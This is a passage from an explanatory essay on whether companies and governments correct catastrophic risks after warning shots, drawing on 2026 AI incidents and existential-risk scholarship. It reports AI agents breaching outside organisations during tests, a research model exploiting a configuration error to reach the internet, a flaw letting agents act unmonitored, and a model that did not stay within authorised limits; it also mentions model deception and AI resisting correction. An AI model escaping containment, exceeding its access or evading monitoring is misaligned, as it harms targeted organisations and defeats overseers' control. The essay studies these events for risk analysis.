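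Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In both cases the developers were running the tests themselves but did not stop the agents from reaching real targets.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access as soon as it learned of the incident. It checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) on models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

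OpenAI had not previously monitored every run that used tools. It estimates that the expanded monitoring under its new safeguards adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. If the system detects a serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

Part of the slowdown had a different cause. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a new model, Astra. This level includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general instruction. OpenAI also said that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

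Bailey recommended this kind of trigger, agreed in advance, for famines. It worked before Astra had caused any known harm, but OpenAI had written the rule and could change it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can also reject the advice of its safety group. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as critical. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement, it began releasing the model with its most dangerous hacking abilities restricted.

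The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training on 1 October.

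During that pause, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving the release protected outside users but did not protect against escapes during research, when the earlier break-ins had happened.

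On 22 October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

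### Promises to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower AI development. He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, while METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

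The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's six researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and the researchers can explain how the removals affect their conclusions. They need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before they publish anything based on what employees tell them. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result completely but leave it considerable control over the evidence.

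Anthropic went further than its September promise on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) first, and that no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as a further experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help improve later ones.

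The delay affects only part of the company's work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security, on top of the dozens already moved. But smaller experiments are continuing, which will make up some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or can check the new one. It adds that Anthropic released new products on 22 September and 9 November, and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. But the best evidence that the delay is real also comes from the post, which reports that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

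### Government action and binding laws

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories' commitments as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

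CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies set their first deadlines on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards a month later, by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her own company sells AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter requirements.

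Legislators had written most of the binding rules before July. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, finalised by April, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power came from a 2024 law, so it is evidence of foresight rather than of learning from the attack on Hugging Face.

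The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that European governments also loosened other rules, postponing duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement took effect on 27 July, two weeks after the attack, but the governments had agreed to it earlier.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the state wins, the company will bear more of the cost of such failures. Tan's proposed deposit would have the same effect, but before any harm occurred.

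| Response | How soon | Binding? | Evidence that it reduced risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause on tool use, July | At once after discovery, a week after the attack ended | No | It stopped the riskiest work while it lasted |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August | Within a month of discovery | No | Stronger isolation and monitoring, but another escape followed |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause, September | At once | No | OpenAI repaired flaws that its own agents had found |
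| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | No | The public was not exposed to it, but OpenAI's own systems still could be |
| White House accord | 11 weeks after the attack began | No | None yet |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators | 18 weeks after the attack began | By contract | None until they report |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Announced four months after it disclosed its models' breaches, though it said no incident had caused the delay | No | None that outsiders can check |
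| State and European laws | Mostly written before the attack | Yes | Too early to judge |

### Did the system correct itself?

The case for relying on later actors is that companies in an expensive race stopped valuable work, some of it within days, published embarrassing details, and invited outsiders to look for more faults. Anthropic delayed its next model, though it said no incident had forced it to. Many forecasters would have predicted a weaker response, and Schubert could reasonably cite this as another example of sleepwalk bias.

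The rising number of known incidents does not by itself show that safety got worse, because a company that monitors more of its agents will discover more misbehaviour. Confidential reporting similarly revealed mistakes that airlines had missed. To judge the trend, researchers would need the number of unauthorised actions per thousand comparable runs before and after the new controls.

The case against relying on later actors is that their corrections were late, short and mostly controlled by the companies that had caused the problem. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Two months later, another model escaped despite the new safeguards. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, though its largest run was delayed for longer. Anthropic's six weeks are more substantial, since Amodei estimates that the leading American companies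 are no more than a few months apart.

Even that six-week delay looks smaller given how much progress has sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, work that used to take 52 weeks would take 26, or 32 with the delay.

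The pauses count against a strict reading of Tan's model, in which companies have no reason to stop while their rivals continue. But his argument concerns a catastrophe that harms everybody equally. The break-ins also threatened OpenAI in particular, with lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust, so it had a private motive to prevent another. A company might respond well to incidents of this kind and still race towards a disaster that would harm everyone else as much as itself.

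Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way, though the company may have gained from its reputation for caution. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) raises the more basic objection that Anthropic wants other companies to copy its safety practices, but also encourages them to race by competing to build superintelligence.

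Barkett and colleagues' test gives a mixed result. Anthropic weakened its pledge in February for competitive reasons, whereas OpenAI tightened its controls in August and September after learning of new dangers. Neither company has enough revisions on record to establish a trend. It would be a worse sign if OpenAI relaxed its monitoring after several quiet months or after a rival released a stronger model.

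According to UA.News, Amodei argued that voluntary restraint is not enough and that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. He wants compulsory testing and limits on how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, but he opposes stopping development altogether. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day with a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Congress has not passed either proposal.

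A government that wanted to halt dangerous AI work would also need the means to do it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends building an "Off Switch" before there is political support for using it. This would consist of the laws, institutions and technical systems needed to monitor advanced AI work and stop it in several countries at once. Barnett and Scher believe a halt will eventually be necessary, but people who doubt this could still want the option. A warning shot might persuade governments to act within days, while agreeing on inspections and tracking specialised chips could take years.

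Anthropic's decision in January will be a more immediate test. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. An extension while rivals keep training would be stronger evidence of restraint than any of the pauses so far. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will need evidence from its evaluators to know whether the safeguards were ready.

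## Whether the record applies to existential risks

The evidence from floods, famines and plane crashes may not apply to a catastrophe that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Companies can learn from the AI incidents of 2026 because everybody survived them.

### No second attempt

People usually manage risk by waiting for a failure, repairing the damage and changing whatever caused it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this method cannot work for existential risks. Somebody has to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it does any harm.

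Bostrom saw other difficulties. Our institutions, moral norms and security policies developed through experience with wars, accidents and epidemics, and may not suit a disaster that nobody has witnessed. Reducing an existential risk is also a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay, so markets may provide too little of it. A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a response either. People predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

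If Bostrom is right, much of the best evidence for relying on later actors doesn't apply to existential risks. Airlines became safe by investigating crashes, Bangladesh built most of its shelters after cyclones had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and donors acted faster in Somalia in 2017 partly because they remembered the 2011 famine. The ozone treaty and Asilomar are better precedents, because governments agreed to cut CFCs before most of the expected harm occurred and biologists paused their experiments before any accident. But the ozone negotiators knew a hole had opened over the Antarctic, and there might be no such warning of an existential catastrophe.

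Bostrom counts the first atomic test as the first existential risk that people created, because some feared it might ignite the atmosphere. He defines risk by what people know at the time, so a danger that later proves impossible still counts. By this definition, people have already handled one existential risk by calculation instead of trial and error. But the calculation showed that they could go ahead, so we cannot tell from this episode whether they would have stopped if it had shown otherwise.

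### Learning from smaller failures

Trial and error could still work if a danger appears in mild forms first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect companies to trust a system with important decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it. A machine that misread its instructions badly enough to endanger humanity would have failed such tests long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

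Repeated trials work well for finding faults that appear whatever the stakes. A fault that occurs in 1% of tasks has about a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 300 trials. But a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction would pass every trial before that point. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception, and that existing safeguards such as financial controls would still limit what the system could do.

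The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that controlling an AI system is not enough unless the system also has the right goals, and that AI will advance and spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The break-ins of 2026 support both sides. They gave developers a warning without doing much harm, but they happened during testing, before anyone had decided to trust the agents with important work.

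The evidence from floods and droughts suggests that people learn only so much from milder events. Harm usually fell when the next event was no more severe, but not when it was much more severe. Governments might likewise learn from a regional epidemic or a limited nuclear war how to handle another of the same size, but remain unprepared for one that threatens everybody.

### The case for resilience

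Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm. Governments would prepare to limit the damage from AI without having to predict exactly what will go wrong. The measures include early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and better tools for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to restricting who can build powerful AI, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and a single breach of the restrictions could leave everyone exposed. They also favour releasing some models openly, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

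*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites cybersecurity as a precedent. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and distributing repairs more efficiently. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find flaws on a scale no human can match, and they have become standard tools for defenders.

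This shows that defenders can catch up after attackers gain an advantage. But they did so by learning from many attacks that they survived, which Bostrom considers impossible for existential risks. Resilience could still reduce those risks by stopping a smaller disaster from growing into an existential one.

Governments have done little to build resilience. In slides about the 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote that there was work to do on catastrophic risks but that "we're on track". By May 2026 he and Kapoor were calling the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They explain that resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the federal government struggles to provide. Resilience therefore depends on the same kind of coordination that has been difficult in climate policy.

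### Two searches for comparable cases

Another way to test Bostrom's argument is to look for past dangers that resemble the future one. In 2013 MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to do this for artificial general intelligence. Together they listed six features that would make a past case informative. The table compares the two cases they examined on each feature.

| Feature of advanced AI | 2008 financial crisis | Smallpox eradication |
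|---|---|---|
| May become a threat at an unpredictable time | Yes, though financial crises recur | No, the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world has little experience of it | No, it was new mainly in scale | Partly, since several countries had already eliminated the disease |
| May require difficult global coordination | National coordination | Yes |
| May require careful work far in advance | Not established | Most of the work came before the campaign |
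| Policy-makers have strong personal motives to succeed | Partly, to protect their reputations | Countries free of smallpox could save the cost of vaccination |
| The outcome would affect the whole world | Less than AI, but more than most cases | Yes, about two million people were dying each year |

Sinick concluded that the financial crisis was "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI well. He judged smallpox only somewhat relevant. He considered climate change a poor match because it would mainly harm poor people far from the decision-makers and was very unlikely to cause extinction. He thought solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a danger. The highest estimate he found for their expected losses was $1.5 trillion over 50 years, compared with about $13 trillion for Americans alone in the financial crisis.

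MIRI called these findings initial and drew no confident conclusions from them. If climate change and smallpox are excluded, the main evidence is a single failure, the financial crisis. Under Laplace's rule of succession, one failure lowers the estimated chance of success next time from 50% to 33%, but this estimate is still very uncertain.

AI Impacts approached the problem differently, by looking for past efforts that resembled early work on AI safety. Its criteria were:

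- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
- Leading scientists are not very concerned.
- The prediction rests on a complicated argument.
- The remedy is useful for little else.
- People get one attempt, with little feedback along the way.
- Work begins at least fifteen years before the expected event.

Three of the four published examples are Szilárd's work on a single danger, nuclear weapons: his secret patent, his campaign to keep nuclear research secret, and his letter with Einstein to President Roosevelt. The fourth is *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined nuclear weapons more than thirty years before anyone built one. This example is doubtful because Wells may not have meant the book as a warning, and a novel is hardly a remedy designed for one danger.

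AI Impacts wanted to know whether successful efforts of this kind are rare because most fail or because people seldom try. Only the first explanation would be a reason for pessimism about AI safety. The list slightly supports the second, because a search for both failures and successes found so few attempts. This is unsurprising, since few people will pay for a narrow remedy to a distant danger that leading scientists doubt. But failed attempts also leave fewer traces, and the search was not exhaustive.

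The criteria also select warnings that are especially likely to be wrong, because leading scientists are often right to be unconcerned. Most of the efforts that meet the criteria may have addressed dangers that never existed, and these would count as neither successes nor failures. AI meets the criteria less well than it used to, because the heads of leading companies now publicly describe the danger and break-ins by their own AI agents provide some feedback.

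### Why decision-makers might do better or worse

Muehlhauser points out that decision-makers would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe. This is also true of other existential risks, and it is a reason for more optimism. The donors who responded late in Somalia were in no danger of starving, and officials in 1925 could not have known that leaded petrol would harm their own grandchildren. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, had a strong reason to avoid a war that might have killed them both.

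Fear for one's own life is a weaker motive when the danger seems unlikely. A selfish president who values their own life at $10 million would value a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points at only $10,000, although it would save about eight million lives on average. Sinick's study for MIRI also suggests that if the Cuban missile crisis carried even a 1% chance of all-out nuclear war, the leaders' conduct would be evidence against relying on such people, because they had so much to lose. He based this on a brief investigation and called it a guess.

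Novelty and speed are reasons to be less optimistic. The delays over Ebola in 2026 show how slowly a health system can recognise even a known virus. New technology can also overcome existing defences before anyone can build better ones. In an example Bostrom gives, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

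Another problem is that hardly any of the disasters in the record involved an intelligent adversary. A terrorist, a hostile state or a misaligned AI system could search for weaknesses and wait for a good moment, which a flood cannot do. Suppose that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another. A random hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

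### Prevention, response and resilience

Existential risks can still leave several opportunities to intervene, even if there is no second chance after the final step. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide a human extinction into three stages. A catastrophe begins, it grows to a global scale, and it reaches everyone. Prevention can block the first stage, response the second and resilience the third. The chance of extinction is:

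*P*(it begins) × *P*(it becomes global, if it begins) × *P*(it reaches everyone, if it becomes global)

If an engineered epidemic has a 20% chance of starting, a 10% chance of then spreading worldwide and a 5% chance of then killing everybody, the risk of extinction is 0.1%. *Defense in depth*, a reference article, points out that halving any of the three figures halves that risk. The most dangerous risks are those with weak defences at all three stages. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore find that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three defences.

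They also warn about events that weaken the defences without themselves threatening extinction. A major war, for example, might make laboratories less secure, stop countries from sharing samples and run down food reserves. If it doubled all three probabilities in the earlier example, the risk would rise eightfold, to 0.8%.

Halving any one of the probabilities has the same effect, but some may be harder to halve than others. The formula also leaves out a benefit of prevention. Halving the first probability in the example would also reduce the chance of a global but survivable epidemic, while better shelters for the last survivors would not.

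History provides plenty of evidence about prevention and response, because governments have stopped some outbreaks before they began to spread and others afterwards. It provides almost no evidence about the last stage, surviving a catastrophe that reaches everyone, because neither the Black Death nor either world war came close to doing so.

### How reliable later actors would have to be

A success rate that is good enough for ordinary disasters may be far too low for existential risks. If humanity faces ten independent dangers and has a 95% chance of averting each, the chance that it averts all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

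| Chance of averting each danger | Chance of averting all ten |
|---|---|
| 67% | 2% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The first row uses the generous success rate from the eight historical cases. Those cases are too few and too varied to establish a rate for existential risks, but they suggest that 99% is very ambitious. The calculation is too pessimistic if the same strengths, such as competent governments, help against all ten dangers. If the dangers were so closely linked that people averted either all of them or none, the chance of averting all ten would equal the chance of averting one, which is 95% in the third row.

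Experience could never confirm that later actors are reliable enough. By the rule of three, people would have to avert about 300 existential dangers in a row to show that they fail less than 1% of the time.

Even a less reliable response greatly reduces a risk. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if nobody responds later, and that work started now would halve this chance.

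| How often the later response succeeds | Remaining risk without work now | Remaining risk with work now | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Half the time | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Early work is less valuable if later actors are likely to prevent the catastrophe anyway. If they would succeed 90% of the time, early work achieves a tenth of what it would if nobody else were going to help. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by half a percentage point still saves about 40 million lives on average.

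Early work can also make the later response more reliable. If the original danger is 10%, raising the response's success rate from 90% to 95% would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%, as much as halving the original danger would. Vaccine factories, inspection agreements and the "Off Switch" for AI are examples of such work.

Someone who is unsure how reliable later actors are should pay most attention to the possibility that they are unreliable. If the risk is 10% without their response, and success rates of 90% and 50% seem equally likely, the remaining risk is 3%. Five sixths of that comes from the possibility that the response works only half the time.

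### How reliance on others can defeat itself

The success rate may also fall if people count on it. MIRI describes how somebody who thinks a risk is large may decide to deal with it personally, whereas somebody who thinks it is small may conclude that "someone should take care of it, it's not going to be me". Confidence that a catastrophe will be prevented makes the risk seem small, so it encourages the people who would have to prevent it to leave the work to others.

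Let *s* be the success rate that everybody expects, and suppose that the true rate is 0.95 − 0.5*s*. If everybody expects a success rate of 90%, they relax and the true rate is only 50%. They think that a 10% danger has shrunk to 1%, but it is really 5%. The only expectation that proves correct is 63%, which leaves a risk of about 3.7%. This is the same kind of calculation as the one for self-defeating warnings, except that here the mistake is too much hope. (The formula is invented.)

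Confidence in a rescue can reduce people's efforts to prevent a disaster, and the traders who trusted the monetary authorities before 2008 are a possible example. Pessimism can reduce effort too, since players in the collective-risk games gave up when their group fell behind. The most useful belief is probably that a rescue is possible but far from assured.

The programmers who repaired computers before 2000 and the Mexican officials who feared famine in the 1940s did not assume that somebody else would act. If past successes depended on such people, the success rate would be lower than the historical one in a world where everybody had read the record and felt reassured.

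### What forecasters disagreed about

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a way to check how much expected responses affect forecasts. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022. The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", who had a strong record on mostly short-term political and economic questions. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the median forecasts for 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

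| Danger and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, specialists in AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Pathogens, superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

The last column is only a rough calculation from medians. It suggests that the superforecasters expected the final layer of defence to be much weaker against AI than against nuclear weapons or disease. On AI, they disagreed with the specialists more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would then kill nearly everybody.

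Part of that disagreement was about how people would respond to dangerous AI. The more optimistic forecasters argued that governments would regulate AI once it became dangerous, that nobody would let it control nuclear weapons, and that armed forces would attack a hostile system before it could secure its supplies. One team warned of a tendency "to under-forecast 'defense'" when there is no base rate, which is similar to Schubert's sleepwalk bias. The pessimists doubted that regulation was possible, expected people to hand over control to AI for efficiency, and feared that it might improve too quickly for anyone to react.

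The teams also disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive this century and whether it could kill nearly everybody. In a survey after the tournament, the specialists who answered put the risk of extinction through AI by 2100 at 2% and the superforecasters put it at 0.225%, a ninefold difference. When both groups assumed that AI able to replace all human labour would exist by 2070, their estimates rose to 6% and 1%. That is still a sixfold difference, so disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only some of the gap.

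A follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that after eight weeks the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. It names four main sources of disagreement: when AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society will respond.

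The institute did not measure how much each one contributed, but society's response could hardly explain the whole gap. If the two groups agreed about everything else, and the concerned group expected every response to fail, the sceptics would have to expect 99.4% of responses to succeed. If all four contributed equally, each would account for a factor of only about 3.6. For example, the sceptics might put the chance that society fails to respond adequately at 25%, and the concerned group might put it at 90%.

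The factors also overlap, because a slower danger gives society more time. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. With four more centuries, people could make and correct many mistakes, so the sceptics had less reason to accept Bostrom's argument that there would be no opportunity to learn.

These forecasts are weak evidence about the true risk. A reader of Hadshar's summary noted that 42% of the tournament's specialists, but only 9% of superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks seriously. Some participants complained that others gave careless answers, including an estimate that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. The superforecasters also seem to have underestimated AI spending. They expected the most expensive training run by 2024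 to cost $35 million, but another reader said GPT-4 had probably cost about $60 million.

The forecasts are better evidence about why people disagree. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the follow-up. According to the institute's notes, three did so because policy-makers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Those three took the start of a response as a reason to expect a better one later. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theoretical arguments would. One of the best questions the groups found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.
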